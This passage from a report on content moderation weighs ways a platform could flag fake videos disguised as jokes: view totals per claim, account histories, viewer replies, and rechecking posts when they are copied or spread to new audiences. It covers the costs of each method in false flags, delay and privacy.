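The number of views on a single video is also a poor trigger. In the first week of December 2025, the Starmer network posted 197 videos that drew 943,000 views, an average of about 4,800 each. A rule that applied only above 100,000 views would probably have missed nearly all of them. The total number of views across all videos that make the same claim would be a better trigger. In September, for example, 39 of the accounts posted about a national curfew.

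The drawback of the new rule is that more jokes get checked. Suppose it selects 5,000 popular comic posts about health, of which 100 are deceptive. A verifier that catches 90 per cent of the deceptive posts and flags 40 per cent of the jokes would flag 90 posts correctly and 1,960 wrongly. People would have to review the flagged posts before the platform restricted any, which would take about 17 hours at half a minute each. Waiting for views to accumulate also delays the checks. Micallef and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the posts in their data, including some that rebutted the 5G theory, appeared within five days of the linked video's upload. They cite an average of 41 days for YouTube to remove misleading Covid videos.

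### What accounts and replies can reveal

A fake announcement may look like a one-off joke until someone sees the rest of the account. The accounts in the Starmer network had names such as "Albion News", followed one another and posted the same stories. Of the 73 accounts, 65 made false claims about new driving laws. This is good evidence that comparing accounts can reveal an operation that a single video would not.

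An account's posting history is less useful when accounts don't last. Most of the network's accounts had started only in May 2025, and a replacement for a deleted account has no record. A record of false statements also can't identify deception by itself, since satirists post mostly false statements too. And when somebody copies a video to another site, viewers there can't see the original account's record.

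The method also requires a platform to keep and analyse what people posted months ago and whom they follow, which considerably reduces privacy for users who have done nothing wrong. Some of these users would be wrongly flagged. Venkatagiri and colleagues point out that marginalised groups often change their behaviour because moderation software has treated them unfairly, and that these changes can look like coordinated deception.

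Replies are more direct evidence of how viewers understand a post. Reporters learned from comments that some viewers believed the petrol announcement, the Starmer videos and the Kimmel monologues. But comments arrive only after people have seen the post, and commenters may not be typical viewers. Some are playing along with a joke. An expert quoted by Smith and Maitland says content farms often control "armies of fake accounts" that create early engagement. The farms could presumably also use these accounts to laugh at a lie so that it looks like comedy, or to pretend to believe a satirist.

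A system could reasonably send a post to a human reviewer when replies suggest that people believe it, without exempting posts that people laugh at. Even that involves analysing comments by people who only reacted to a video, and their comments may reveal their politics or health.

### Checking again when a post travels

The prank and the dance video support a different remedy, which is to repeat claim detection when a post reaches a new audience. The trigger could be a new caption, a repost by an unrelated account or a sudden rise in views from people who don't follow the original poster. A video of a ship under an enormous wave shows why the first decision shouldn't be permanent. Copies labelled as AI had been online since at least March 2026, but the video was circulating as real footage in October, according to a third Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026).

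Rechecking a video as soon as someone reposts it adds little delay and takes less work than checking every post repeatedly, but the platform has to recognise the copy. TikTok told Full Fact that once it learns of a fake that breaks its rules, it creates detection rules to catch similar versions. A filter would need to do the same for posts it had dropped as harmless. To recognise the alien prank, it would have had to keep a digital fingerprint of a family video for two years.

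Matching software can also group posts that don't belong together, as probably happened with the Lavra photographs. When it finds a match, the platform should review the new post separately instead of copying the old verdict in either direction. Otherwise, the platform could penalize the dancer's original, clearly labelled video because of what a stranger later wrote about it.

No single company can see everywhere a claim spreads. The curfew video drew 430,000 views on TikTok, and a post on X about the same claim drew 760,000. Unless the companies share fingerprints, X can't know that the video came from an account that mass-produces fake news. Sharing them would help companies recognize such videos faster, but it would also let one company's mistake spread to the others.
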